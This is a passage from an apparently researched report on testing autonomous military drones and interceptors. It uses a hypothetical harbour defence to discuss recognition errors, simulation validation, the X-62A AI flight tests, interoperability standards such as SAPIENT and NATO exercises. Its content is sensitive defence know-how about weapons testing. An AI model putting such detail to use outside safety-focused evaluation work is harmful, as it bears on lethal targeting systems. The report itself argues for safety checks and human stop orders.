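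The synthetic drones were more uniform in temperature than real ones. The researchers also made them glow more strongly against dark backgrounds to keep them visible. This is reasonable for training, but a test set made this way would omit many of the hardest cases. Lenhard and colleagues found that one detector missed 65% of drones whose temperature was close to that of their surroundings, compared with 38% of the others. Before testers rely on synthetic images, they should recreate some real scenes synthetically and check that the software makes the same mistakes in both versions.

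A test set can also leave out the objects that cause false alarms. Every real image that Liiv and colleagues used to score their detectors contained a drone, and none contained a bird. Their results therefore cannot show how often the detectors would mistake a bird for a drone, even though some of the training data included birds to reduce such mistakes.

A detector can perform much worse in some conditions than its average suggests. The one that Lenhard and colleagues analysed most closely missed 54% of drones overall, but 12% over water and 68% in urban scenes. An attack drone at the harbour might cross open water and then pass in front of the ferry terminal, moving from the easiest background to the hardest.

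Finally, the tested model may differ from the one used on the drone, because engineers often compress a model to fit on a drone's small computer. The manual requires testers to consider the effects of compression. They should run the original and compressed versions on the same recordings and examine every disagreement, because the two can have the same error rate but make different errors. For example, each might wrongly select 10 of 10,000 harmless craft as targets, but all ten of the compressed version's errors might be police drones.

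Changes that seem harmless need the same check. When Levy Birkental and colleagues gave a detector sharper images than it had trained on, its recall for small drones fell from 95% to 92% in clear air and from 62% to 52% in light fog.

### Why a correct label does not justify an attack

Recognition software classifies an object by what it looks like. The law of armed conflict also requires that the target be a military objective, that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and that the attacker take feasible precautions. If the harbour software correctly identifies an attack drone above a crowded ferry, this counts as a success in the recognition test, but shooting the drone down could drop its explosives on the passengers. The drone could also be a captured one that the port's own staff are flying in an exercise, in which case shooting it down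 would be an unintended attack.

Information from sources other than the image can be wrong too. Lawfare describes an apparent US strike on an Iranian elementary school in March 2026 that killed at least 175 people, mainly schoolgirls. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that links the strike to failures in the military's ageing target databases. An image classifier could have correctly labelled the building as a building without showing that children were inside.

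Ukrainian drone makers told Military Times that they always leave the final decision to strike to a human operator, and one said this was to protect civilians. As the Tornado shootdown showed, this helps only if the operator has information beyond the software's label. A recognition test in the harbour should therefore record what the operator could see when each wrong target was selected, including the camera image, the craft's course and any reply identifying it as friendly.

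## Testing decisions in simulation

To test decisions, testers need a simulator that calculates the consequences of each one. If a harbour interceptor turns away from a police drone, its camera records a different scene, the police drone may alter course, and the operator may react. A recording cannot reflect these changes, but it works for testing recognition because the software's answer does not affect what comes next.

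### Many cheap runs, then a few accurate ones

No test method is both broad and accurate. The Pentagon's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* explains that methods covering huge numbers of situations do so by simplifying each one, while the most accurate tests are slow and expensive, so few can be run. It recommends alternating between the two kinds of test.

Suppose the harbour testers define 1,000 combinations of visibility, wind, boat traffic, jamming and target behaviour, and run a fast but less accurate simulation 100 times for each. One interceptor decides correctly every time in 700 combinations, almost never in 100, and sometimes in the other 200. The guidebook advises using the more accurate tests on those 200, because testers learn little from a test whose result they can already predict.

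If the results of the accurate tests match those of the simpler ones, the testers widen the scope and repeat the cycle. They might start with the decision software alone, given perfect labels, then add the camera and recognition software, and finally test the complete interceptor. If the results differ, the simpler simulation usually contains a wrong assumption. Engineers correct it and rerun the earlier cases.

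The weak point is that the simulator may be wrong about the 700 combinations that look safe. For example, a simulator that doesn't model sun glare will miss the errors that glare causes at sunset. It would be sensible to reserve some of the accurate tests, perhaps ten out of 40, for conditions in which the simulation predicts no failures.

### What each method can show

The guidebook describes a range of methods between cheap simulation and a full operational test. Five of them bear most directly on decisions:

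| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation faster than real time | Which of millions of situations lead to bad decisions | Anything the models leave out, including delays in the real computer |
| Tests on the actual onboard computer | Whether decisions come in time | Errors in the simulated sensors and surroundings |
| Formal verification | That a stated rule holds in every case the model contains | Anything outside the model |
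| Operators in simulators | Whether people notice errors and trust the system too much or too little | How people behave when the danger is real |
| Live vehicles facing simulated threats | How the real vehicle flies and decides | Errors in the simulated threat, and often in the real sensors |

Testing on the onboard computer matters because a correct decision can come too late. If software takes 0.1 seconds to decide on a desktop machine and 0.6 seconds on the interceptor, an attack drone at full speed travels 25 metres further before the interceptor responds. Some decision software also works properly only at normal speed, so running it faster can produce behaviour that would never occur in flight.

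Model checking is a mathematical method of formal verification. Engineers describe the system as a finite set of situations and the permitted changes between them. A simple model of a harbour interceptor could record its operating state (four options), its link (working or not), any stop order (active or not), the target's label (attack drone, harmless or unknown) and whether the operator has had 10 seconds to object. That makes 96 combinations. A program starts with the interceptor on patrol and follows every permitted change until it finds no new combinations. If the program finds a combination in which the interceptor's state is "attack" while a stop order is active, it prints the steps that led there.

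Engineers can also build a proof with interactive software, or analyse the code without running it to find faults such as two processes waiting for each other forever. All these methods need specialists, require a lot of resources for large systems and work poorly when the physical surroundings are complicated. A proof that the interceptor always obeys stop orders does not cover an order lost to jamming if the model assumes that orders arrive instantly.

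### Searching for failures automatically

A program can look for such cases by varying the test conditions automatically. The guidebook borrows one technique, automatic domain randomisation, from the training of AI models. The program randomly changes the surroundings, such as light and weather, and the system's own condition, such as sensor noise. Testers set the range for each change, and they will miss failures if a range is too narrow.

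In the simulated harbour, testers could search for cases where a stop order fails. In each run, an interceptor is chasing a mislabelled police drone, and the operator gives one stop order at a random moment within a minute. The radio link fails once in that minute, for a random time of up to 10 seconds. The control station repeats an undelivered order for 3 seconds and then stops. The interceptor takes half a second to react to an order, and breaks off the chase by itself if the link is down for 5 seconds. The chase is long enough that the interceptor can obey an order a few seconds late and still avoid a collision.

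On average, 10,000 runs would produce these results:

| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| Breaks off within the required 2 seconds | 9,607 |
| Breaks off late, after at most 5.5 seconds | 360 |
| Never breaks off and hits the police drone | 33 |

The next step is to look for outliers, results far from the rest. Statistical tools often find them by counting how many standard deviations a result lies from the average. Here the 33 collisions stand out without any statistics. Reporting only the share of orders not obeyed in time, 3.9%, would lump them together with the late responses.

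The testers then look for the boundary where the result changes. They fix the stop order at the start of the gap in the link and vary only the length of the gap:

| Gap in the link | What the interceptor does |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Breaks off after 1.5 seconds |
| 2 seconds | Breaks off after 2.5 seconds |
| 4 seconds | Never breaks off |
| 6 seconds | Breaks off after 5.5 seconds |
| 10 seconds | Breaks off after 5.5 seconds |

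The program repeatedly halves the intervals on either side of 4 seconds and needs six more runs to place the edges of the dangerous region to within a quarter of a second. Collisions occur when the gap lasts between 3 and 5 seconds, because the station gives up after 3 seconds but the interceptor does not notice a lost link until 5. Someone who tested only a working link and a 10-second gap would have missed the fault.

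With many more variables, random runs may never include a rare combination. A guided search scores each run by how close it came to failure, makes small changes to the worst runs and keeps any changes that bring them closer to failure. In this example the delay grows as the gap lengthens from 1 to 3 seconds, so the search would move towards the collisions. As with a hostile team's results, testers should report failures found this way separately from those found in random runs.

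The testers next reproduce a few gaps of between 3 and 5 seconds on a bench with the real radio and onboard computer. If the real radio stores the order and delivers it after the gap, the simulator is wrong and must be fixed. If the fault is real, the maker could have the station repeat the order until the interceptor confirms it. In either case, the testers rerun all 10,000 cases. They should also test in a simulator whether operators notice an undelivered order and send it again.

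In failure path testing, testers cause a fault on purpose, such as a garbled message, a full memory or a crashed program, and check that the system recovers or fails in a controlled way. The guidebook recommends automating these tests and repeating them after every software change.

### Checking the simulator itself

The Pentagon's binding manual *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) applies when simulation replaces live data that an operational test needs. The test agency must set the acceptable uncertainty at the start and approve the simulator for a particular use. Nobody may validate the simulator with the data used to build it, because a model tuned to reproduce 20 flights will agree with those flights.

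The manual's companion, the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025), recommends comparing averages, spread and other features of the simulated and live results. The average alone can mislead. Suppose the harbour swarm selects attack drones at an average of 2.6 kilometres from the tanks both in simulation and in live trials, but the standard deviation is 200 metres in simulation and 500 metres in the trials. If the distances follow a bell curve, the simulated swarm selects 99.9% of attack drones at or beyond the required 2 kilometres, but the real one selects only 88% and fails the 95% requirement.

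Testers should also compare the types of failure, since a simulator can match the real failure rate while producing different errors. If the simulated failures were all late decisions and the real ones were all wrong labels, the simulator would probably mispredict the results of any change that affected only one type.

How much a simulation may differ from live trials depends on the practical effect of the difference. The simulation guidebook warns that with enough data even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. If selection distances have a standard deviation of 300 metres, 3,600 live and 3,600 simulated encounters would be enough to detect a difference of 20 metres, which an attack drone covers in 0.4 seconds. With live trials, the more likely mistake is missing a difference that matters. After five live flights the average is uncertain by about 370 metres either way,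 so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the simulator is right.

A better rule is to set a limit beforehand, say 100 metres, and require the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference between the live and simulated averages to fall within it. If the averages are 50 metres apart, meeting the rule takes about 140 live flights, even with unlimited simulated ones. Testers who can run only 30 live flights should say before they start that they will accept a wider limit, and explain how that affects their conclusions.

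Simulated runs are much cheaper than live tests, so *Statistical Methods Development Work for M&S Validation* (Miller, 2023) recommends sampling conditions more finely in a simulator than in a live test. Testers can spread runs evenly over the whole range of conditions and fit a metamodel, a simple statistical model that predicts the simulator's output for conditions between the ones they ran. The metamodel also shows which conditions affect the output most, and so where live data would be most useful.

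None of this validates a simulator for conditions in which nobody has flown. The Department of Defense manual allows testers to extrapolate from physical laws or to validate a model one part at a time, but warns that missing live data may prevent approval. For the harbour, testers could validate the radio model on a bench and the flight model over an empty range. They would still lack evidence of how an enemy would respond to the interceptors, and more runs of the same simulator would not provide it.

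### The X-62A flights, 2022 to 2024

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the best-known programme to take decision software from simulation to flight, Air Combat Evolution. In August 2020, one of the programme's AI programs beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. In December 2022, developers in the programme loaded their software into the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California.

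DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes those first flights. A real aircraft flew against simulated opponents with simulated weapons, and a safety pilot was ready to take over. The programme manager reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". The Aviationist (2026) reports 12 flights between 1 and 16 December, which ACE shared with an Air Force programme on longer-range combat. Engineers could switch between the two programmes' software in minutes, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory.

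The team made 21 flights by September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that the programme then flew the X-62A against an F-16 with a human pilot. The tests moved from defensive to offensive manoeuvres and ended with nose-to-nose passes as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed, 2,000 feet takes just over a second. The team also tested whether the software obeyed combat training rules, avoided collisions and kept a clear line of fire.

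Flight tests revealed a problem that simulation had missed. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the developers, says that pilots found the AI too aggressive when closing in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied its closing speed to its distance from the opponent. Engineers added this to the training, and the company reports immediate improvements in precision and safety. Simulated opponents give no feedback that an approach feels dangerous, so training gives the software no incentive to slow down unless the scoring includes a limit.

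The safety pilots did not have to take over during the dogfights. Defense News (2024) reports that officials would not say how often the AI won, and that they said the purpose was to show that such software could be tested safely. The flights are better evidence of that than of the software's reliability. Even if no pilot had needed to take over on any of the 21 flights, this would only show that the takeover rate was below 13% per flight, and only if the software had stayed the same, but it changed by an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. The demonstrations continued in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE*.

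### What followed in 2025 and 2026

Have Remy, a later project on the X-62A, followed the guidebook's cycle more closely. During 2025, students at the Air Force Test Pilot School and engineers from Lockheed Martin tested AI software for evading missiles. Aerospace America reports that they began with dozens of versions, moved the best from simple to more realistic simulators, and chose at least five for about six live flights against simulated missiles that autumn. On one flight, the software tried to turn left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats.

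The participants wanted to know whether skills learned in simulation carried over to flight, not whether the jet dodged every missile, since some simulated missiles were impossible to evade. They agreed that the skills had carried over, and Lockheed Martin described the transfer as "robust" after more than 100 test points and billions of simulated missions. The project also tested algorithms that monitor how closely the AI's flying matches its simulated performance. The published accounts give no figure for the match, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would meet a limit set in advance.

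In July 2026, DARPA announced flights of a standard F-16 converted to AI control, so this testing no longer depends on a single aircraft (DARPA, 2026). The X-62A, meanwhile, began using a real sensor, an infrared pod. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the pod guided 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights. The target was a live T-38 jet, according to *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026). These intercepts test sensing and deciding together, which flights against simulated opponents cannot do.

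*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (October 2026), a study of a small interceptor drone, shows how simulation and flight can differ. The first flights went badly, and the researchers could not tell whether the flight software or the drone's perception was at fault. They switched to a virtual target to judge the flight software separately, and the software then behaved much as it had in simulation.

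Two differences between simulation and flight remained. The software had learned with 40 to 50 data updates a second, but earlier flights had supplied only 10 to 20. The simulation also ended when the drone reached its target, whereas the real drone flew through the virtual target and, in three of six engagements, turned violently to find it again. A harbour simulator that stopped at the moment of attack would likewise not show what an interceptor does after a miss, when it may be heading for the ferry terminal.

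### Project Zeus

In October 2023, Britain tried a different mix of live and simulated evidence at Radnor Range in Wales. *Project Zeus*, the government's account, describes a three-day demonstration by ten small and medium-sized companies for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The companies built a layered digital copy of the range and connected existing models of military systems to the defence ministry's simulation software. They could examine uncrewed systems in the copy under different weather, terrain and satellite-navigation conditions, then check the results in live trials at the range.

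Simulating a copy of the real test range makes validation easier because testers can run the same scenario in simulation and with a real vehicle. If the harbour testers had a digital copy of the port, they could fly one interceptor along a recorded route and compare its decisions with the simulated ones second by second. With a simulator of an imaginary port, they could compare only averages.

The government's list of successes is mostly about building the test bed. It includes connecting the models quickly and improving the companies' radar and radio sensing ranges, but no measure of how closely the synthetic results matched the live ones. Project Zeus therefore demonstrated that ten companies could assemble a shared test range quickly. A buyer would still need the live comparison before accepting a synthetic result in place of a flight. If the companies improved a sensor between the synthetic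 and live runs, the buyer would also need to repeat the synthetic runs with the new sensor, because otherwise the two sets of results would come from different systems.

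## Testing whether systems from different makers work together

The companies in Project Zeus connected their models quickly, but systems can exchange messages and still fail to work together. Zuppello (2023), writing for Finabel, a European centre for army interoperability, quotes a 1967 US definition of interoperability. It requires systems to exchange services and to use them "to operate effectively together". For the harbour interceptors, this takes a working link, correctly formed messages, a shared understanding of what the messages mean, and compatible behaviour. Each needs its own test:

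| What must work | How it could fail in the harbour | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Link | Jamming delays one maker's messages by 3 seconds | Send numbered messages under jamming, count the losses and measure the delays |
| Format | One maker's messages leave out the target's number | Check every message automatically against the written standard |
| Meaning | One maker reports height above sea level, the other height above the launch pad | Fly a drone along a known path and compare both makers' reports with its true position |
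| Behaviour | Each maker's interceptor leaves a target to the other | Fly mixed groups and record which interceptor does what |

Two systems can exchange valid messages but interpret them differently, and this is easy to miss because the messages look correct. If one maker measures height from sea level and the other from a launch pad on a roof 30 metres above the sea, a height of 120 metres will mean places 30 metres apart. The US Navy has had problems like this for decades. *Navy Interoperability*, from the American research organisation CNA, describes a 1984 test of Aegis, the Navy's air-defence system, which tracked aircraft very well but was much less effective at sharing the tracks over data links. Combat systems are all supposed to follow the same data-link standards, but each processes the messages in its own way.

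Behaviour can clash even when both makers understand every message. Suppose the harbour's shared software assigns an attack drone to two interceptors, one from maker A and one from maker B, and lets them settle which one goes. A's interceptors leave a target to whichever interceptor is nearer. B's leave it to whichever claimed it first. Four cases are possible:

| First to claim | Nearer | A's interceptor | B's interceptor |
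|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Pursues | Stays |
| B | B | Stays | Pursues |
| B | A | Pursues | Pursues |
| A | B | Stays | Stays |

In the last case, nobody pursues the attack drone. This would never happen in a group from one maker, because either rule alone always picks one interceptor. Testers could also miss this failure in a mixed group if the interceptor that claimed first was always nearer, so they should stage all four cases.

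### What a conformance test can cover

A conformance test checks one system against a written interface standard, without the other systems it will work with. Apex is a free program for checking and routing messages under SAPIENT, a British standard for counter-drone equipment. *Apex SAPIENT Middleware*, from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), says the program can check that a message has all the required fields and no unknown fields or codes, that its identifiers have the right format, that its timestamps are plausible, and that Apex supports the sender's version of the standard.

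These checks are useful, but a misleading message can pass them. In the sample settings, *Apex* accepts messages with timestamps up to 0.9 seconds old. If a sensor's clock is 0.8 seconds behind, its messages pass, and the receiving software may place an attack drone flying at full speed 40 metres from its true position. *Apex* has an optional correction for clocks that disagree, so the problem has presumably come up before.

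Another option, which the developers added for a particular trial, discards detections below a confidence threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and detections with a score of 0.4 are right 40% of the time for one maker's system and 80% for another's. The filter would discard both makers' detections, although the second maker's are mostly correct.

A conformance test can therefore check the format thoroughly but the link only partly, because a bench test does not reproduce the harbour's jamming. It can check meaning only where the standard gives an exact definition and the tester knows the right answer, as with height. It cannot check whether systems behave compatibly, because it tests one system alone.

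### What the main standards fix

NATO's STANAG 4586 lets a control station operate uncrewed aircraft from different makers. A software module for each type of aircraft translates the standard messages into that aircraft's own commands. The agreement defines five degrees of control, from receiving an aircraft's sensor data second-hand to full control including launch and recovery. Two products can comply and still offer different degrees. For example, a police control station might show an interceptor's camera picture but not be able to recall the interceptor, so a buyer should ask which degree a maker has tested.

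The SAPIENT standard connects sensors and "effectors", such as jammers and interceptors, to fusion software that combines the sensors' reports and assigns tasks. The British government's guidance, *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing*, explains that the standard defines what information components exchange but not how they work internally. When a sensor joins the network, it transmits what it can detect and its expected margin of error, according to sUAS News' *From UK prototype to Nato standard* (2026). Version 2 covers the interfaces between sensors, effectors and fusion software, according to BSI (2024), the British standards body. This suits the harbour's control station, but the standard does not appear to specify how two interceptors should divide targets between themselves.

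The US Air Force's government reference architecture for autonomy separates mission software, which decides what an aircraft should do, from the flight software that controls a particular aircraft, so the Air Force can buy the two from different companies. The US Navy's Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture similarly divides the software inside uncrewed vessels into functions, such as manoeuvring and sensor management, and standardises the messages between them. Both architectures make it easier to replace one company's software with another's, but they do not guarantee that two vehicles will make compatible choices when they meet.

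INTERACT was a European study of standards for uncrewed vehicles on land, at sea and in the air. It began in June 2021 with 19 participants from 11 countries and a grant of about €1.5 million. In April 2023 its members simulated handing over an uncrewed vehicle from one control station to another, including an ally's. Defence Industry Europe reports that the simulation showed which existing standards to use and where standards were missing. The study produced a roadmap because developing a full standard was outside its scope. According to Zuppello, the project favoured building on NATO's standardisation agreements. Janes reports that NATO has since used another of these agreements, STANAG 4817, to pass data from uncrewed boats in the Baltic to its maritime command.

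| Standard | What it fixes | Public conformance test |
|---|---|---|
| STANAG 4586 | Messages between control stations and uncrewed aircraft | None apparent from NATO |
| SAPIENT | Messages between sensors, effectors and fusion software | Free test harness for version 2 |
| US Air Force architecture | Interface between mission and flight software | None apparent |
| US Navy architecture | Messages between functions inside a vessel's software | None apparent |
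| INTERACT | Nothing yet, only a roadmap | None |

The SAPIENT harness checks the messages a component produces and can send it test messages. Makers certify their own compliance, according to sUAS News, so a buyer should ask for the harness results and the version of the software that produced them.

SAPIENT's status in NATO is less clear than its promoters suggest. Savage (2023), in *NATO to adopt SAPIENT as C-UAS standard*, reported a plan for a full standardisation agreement, which 14 countries would have to approve over a year starting in 2024. NATO now intends to issue a voluntary recommendation, called a STANREC, instead. In August, Defence Online (2026) treated the adoption of STANREC 4869 as complete, but the British guidance, still online in November, states that NATO "will be adopting" SAPIENT. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Katalog chinnih standartiv NATO*, a list of current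 NATO standards with entries from as late as April 2026, does not include number 4869, though NATO may have issued it since then. A harbour contract should avoid the question by naming the British document and its version, BSI Flex 335 version 2.

### A multi-maker event, step by step

NATO's counter-drone Technical Interoperability Exercise (TIE) tests systems from different makers with one another, which a conformance test does not do. The 2026 round took place in the Netherlands from 11 to 22 May. NCIA, the NATO agency that organised it, reports about 300 participants from 40 companies, with more than 60 commercial systems and 40 command applications, in *Allies and industry test the latest counter-drone technology during NATO exercise* (2026).

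**Preparation.** NCIA provides the network and defines how the command systems connect, so every maker starts with the same setup. Makers can check their messages with the SAPIENT harness before they travel. Harbour testers should also record each maker's software version, set all clocks from one source and agree how to measure height. Otherwise they may spend the event tracing faults they could have found beforehand.

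The best public evidence of how NATO records pairwise tests comes from a participant, the company Airwayz. According to its announcement, carried by Autonomy Global as *Airwayz Overwatch Leads Team Bravo at NATO TIE26, Receives SAPIENT Interoperability Certificate* (2026), NCIA certified that the company's command software had connected with 31 fusion nodes and 15 edge nodes (SAPIENT's term for sensors and effectors). The announcement also mentions 31 sensors, which is more than the total number of edge nodes, so the company may have swapped the two node counts.

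A count of successful connections is a poor measure of reliability without the number of attempts. A product that connected with 46 partners out of 46 would get the same certificate as one that connected with 46 out of 100. A connection also does not show that each system interpreted the other's messages correctly. With 60 systems and 40 command applications, there are 2,400 possible pairs, or 240 for each of the exercise's ten weekdays, so the exercise could hardly have tested every pair thoroughly.

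For each pair in the harbour, testers should check the link first, then the format, the meaning and the behaviour. If two interceptors both stay away from a target, their rules may clash, or one may not have received the other's claim. Testers can tell these causes apart only if they have already checked the link.

**Joint scenarios.** Makers in the 2026 exercise formed four teams, and each faced the same simulated attack. Airwayz's software combined one team's sensor reports into a single air picture and sent tasks directly to effectors. Airwayz says only a handful of command systems managed to send tasks directly. If so, most could receive reports from other makers' equipment but could not direct it.

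Testing every team against the same attack makes their results comparable, but it does not show which of a team's systems caused a failure. If Team Alpha lost a track, the cause could be its radar, its command software or the way the two work together. To find out which, testers could swap one system at a time between teams and repeat the attack.

NATO's counter-drone exercise has become more demanding. The 2023 round tested communication protocols and the exchange of tracks, alerts and images, without live firing, according to Shephard Media's *NATO reveals details of C-UAS exercise*. NCIA's *NATO tests counter drone technology during interoperability exercise* (2024) describes tests of links to existing air and missile defences. The 2026 round also tested interceptors against "enemy" drones.

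NCIA's main scoring criteria in 2026 were track stability, the integration of sensors with command systems, identification, and the effectiveness of the whole chain up to the engagement. The last criterion matters because small failure rates at each step combine into a larger one for the whole chain. If tracking, identification, task transfer and interception each succeed 95% of the time, and their failures are independent, the whole chain succeeds only 81% of the time. Testers also need the separate scores to find out which step to fix.

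NATO does not appear to have published the scores or the pass marks. Products that proved interoperable could go on to Baltic Trust, an exercise with the Latvian armed forces in August. NCIA (2026) describes the exercise as a test of operators and tactics as well as technology, under realistic military conditions.

### The British, American and Australian swarm experiment

The public account of the most relevant swarm experiment so far is much less detailed. In 2026 Britain, the United States and Australia connected their drone swarms during the British Army's annual warfighting experiment, near the training village of Copehill Down in southern England. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) reports that a British swarm sent what it found to a British server, which passed it to American and Australian servers. The countries also shared training images for their recognition software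 and worked on common rules for what a swarm may do.

Participants spent the first two weeks of the three-week experiment preparing and planning. In the third, the nations took turns flying live missions to check how well data passed between the systems. Taking turns is a sensible precaution, given that drone boats from two makers collided in a US Navy test in 2025. However, if only one nation's swarm was in the air at a time, the missions tested the link, the format and perhaps the meaning of the messages, but not whether the swarms would get in each other's way or each leave a target for the other.

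The British Army does not report how many drones took part, how long shared data took to arrive, whether anything failed, or any scores. It describes the sharing as instant, while UK Defence Journal (2026) calls it "near real time". The difference matters for a defensive swarm because an attack drone at full speed would travel 100 metres during a two-second delay. The Army also does not explain what happened when a server failed or jamming cut its link, although everything the nations shared passed through those servers. Next year's experiment is supposed to combine real and virtual drones to reach the size of a combat swarm, and it would be more informative if the armies published these figures.

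### From 66 pairs to 594

The harbour has only two makers, so there is one pair to test. A larger programme might have 12. Each maker has 11 possible partners, and counting each pair once gives:

12 × 11 / 2 = 66

Suppose each maker has three software versions in use: an old one on drones awaiting an update, the current one, and a new one on trial. Each pair of makers then has nine combinations of versions to test, for a total of 594. If each test takes half a day and testers run one at a time, the 66 tests needed for one version per maker take 33 days, and all 594 take 297. With space to run six tests at once, all 594 take about 50 days. A fourth version from any one maker would add 33 tests.

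NATO's largest interoperability event tests only a small fraction of the possible pairs of systems. The NATO Joint Force Training Centre's *Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise* (2025) reports more than 25,000 tests of 573 military systems and capabilities, most of them unrelated to drones. These could form 163,878 pairs, so even if no test repeated a pair, the exercise covered about 15% of them. Many of those systems never need to communicate directly, but interceptors that share a small area of sky do.

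Testers can reduce the work in several ways:

| Remedy | Tests for 12 makers with three versions each | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Version freeze | 66 | Makers cannot fix faults or respond to new threats during the freeze |
| Common reference system | 36 | Two products may work with the reference but not with each other |
| Shared simulator | 594, but automated | The simulator may leave out what causes the failure |

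A version freeze requires each maker to field one version for an agreed period. This makes the results easy to interpret but conflicts with the speed that buyers want. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Request for Information RFI-ACT-SACT-25-102* (2025) asked industry for counter-drone packages adaptable "within months versus years". A one-month freeze before each event seems tolerable, but a one-year freeze would give attackers a long time to exploit any weakness they found.

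With a common reference system, each maker tests each version of its product against one trusted product instead of against every competitor's. This works well for links and formats, but it can miss clashes in behaviour. Suppose the reference interceptor always pursues a target unless another interceptor is already pursuing it. Maker A's interceptor leaves a target to whichever interceptor is nearer, and maker B's leaves it to whichever claimed it first. Both could pass tests alongside the reference, but if A claims a target first and B is nearer, each will leave it to the other. Tolerances cause a similar problem. If each maker's clock may differ from the reference by 0.3 seconds, two makers' clocks may differ from each other by 0.6 seconds.

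A shared simulator can run every maker's software together. At ten minutes per pair, one computer would finish all 594 pairs in about four days. CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* (2025) also recommends common simulation tools because products developed against the same simulator should become more compatible, even if engineers at different companies don't coordinate directly. However, the makers have to supply their actual software, perhaps in sealed form to protect trade secrets. A simulator with perfect radio links also would not reveal a clash that occurs only when messages arrive late.

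The best plan probably combines all three. Makers check every new version against the reference system, the simulator runs every pairing, and testers freeze the versions shortly before the live event. They can then use the live trials for the pairs that failed or nearly failed in simulation, plus a few random pairs that passed. This plan covers only two makers at a time, but some faults appear only when three makers' systems interact, and twelve makers form 220 groups of three.

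### When two weapons disagree about a target

CNAS opens its report with a fictional case set in 2035. A surveillance drone flying at 5,000 metres spots what looks like an enemy tank among trees. A commander sends two loitering munitions (drones that search or circle before striking), each from a different maker. One identifies the object as an enemy tank and the other as a friendly personnel carrier, both with high confidence. Jamming prevents the drones from contacting a human, and their batteries are running low.

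The munitions can share their exact target identifications and still disagree, so better messages would not solve this problem. They need a rule for what to do next. CNAS does not choose one, but it considers trusting the surveillance drone, which may have the best sensors, or calling off the strike if any drone's identification is uncertain. It also considers the possibility that each munition follows its own logic, in which case one might attack while the other holds back.

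The choice has measurable consequences. Suppose each harbour maker's software selects 95% of attack drones and wrongly selects 1 in 1,000 harmless craft, and their errors are independent:

| Rule | Attack drones selected | Harmless craft wrongly selected |
|---|---|---|
| Both must agree | 90.25% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One maker always decides | 95% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Either is enough | 99.75% | About 1 in 500 |

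Requiring the labels to agree prevents almost all wrong selections, but it meets the harbour's 95% requirement only if someone resolves disagreements in time. Accepting either label exceeds the limit on wrong selections. Shared training images, like those the three nations exchanged, could make the systems' errors coincide. If the errors coincided completely, all three rules would give the same result as one maker's system alone, so testers should measure how often they coincide.

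Pilots can rely on intuition, training and communication, whereas autonomous systems need their coordination programmed in advance, according to the announcement of the CNAS report (CNAS, 2025). The report, by Josh Wallin, therefore proposes behavioural standards comparable to the procedures that human operators learn. These would cover matters such as how systems from different makers keep out of each other's way and avoid each other's fire. Testing authorities would certify that systems are compatible enough.

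The harbour's rules on conflicting labels and lost links apply to both makers' interceptors, so they are already a small behavioural standard. Under these rules, both munitions in Wallin's case would turn away. That might let an enemy tank escape, but it would protect a friendly vehicle. Testers can check whether the interceptors follow the rules by giving one a false label, cutting the operator's link and recording what each one does.

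### The case against common standards

One objection is that standards may freeze immature designs. If officials had fixed a rule for dividing targets five years ago, makers might now be unable to use a better one. Clark argues in *Emerging Technology Horizons* that the Pentagon cannot predict every combination of forces it will need. He favours tools that let systems with different data formats exchange information on demand, such as STITCHES, which grew out of DARPA-funded work.

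This is a good argument against fixing every message format early. It is a weaker argument against fixing behavioural rules early, because a translator can convert a height above the launch pad into a height above sea level but cannot determine which interceptor should give way. Standards can also change. BSI published the first version of SAPIENT in July 2023 and the second in March 2024, according to *New milestone as BSI publishes updated SAPIENT standard*. A change of message format reduced the bandwidth SAPIENT needs by about 60%, sUAS News reports. After such changes, old and new versions have to coexist, so testers must include mixed versions of the standard as well as of the products.

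Behavioural standards could also reveal tactics. An enemy who knows that interceptors hold back when their labels conflict has a reason to build drones that confuse one maker's software. Keeping the whole standard secret would help, but it would make independent testing harder and exclude some makers and allies. One compromise is to publish the rules that protect bystanders and friendly forces but restrict details such as confidence thresholds and the results of tests with disguised drones. An enemy could still learn something from the published rules, so the hostile test team should have them too and try to exploit them.

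The most serious objection to a common standard is that it can spread one flaw to every system that uses it. If both makers of the harbour's interceptors use the same free program to read messages, one malformed message could disable all twelve instead of six. Separate programs written to the same standard reduce this risk, but they do not help if the standard is wrong. The harbour's original coordination rule, which reassigned a target after a stop order, would have been dangerous however well each maker had programmed it.

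These objections are reasons to keep the common standard narrow. Makers need common rules for stop orders, conflicting labels, lost links and giving way, because a disagreement about any of these can cause a collision or a wrongful attack. They can keep their own methods for searching, pursuing and choosing routes as long as the mixed group meets its requirements. Testers should send deliberately malformed messages to every product. They should also test the common rules in simulation before any maker has to adopt them.

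## Testing how a swarm behaves as a whole

The twelve harbour interceptors can fail as a group even if each one passes its own tests and every pair works together. Some faults appear only when many drones use the same radio channel, fly in the same airspace or make the same mistake about a target. Testers therefore need requirements for the group as well as for each drone, and methods that measure the group directly.

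### How sound members make an unsound group

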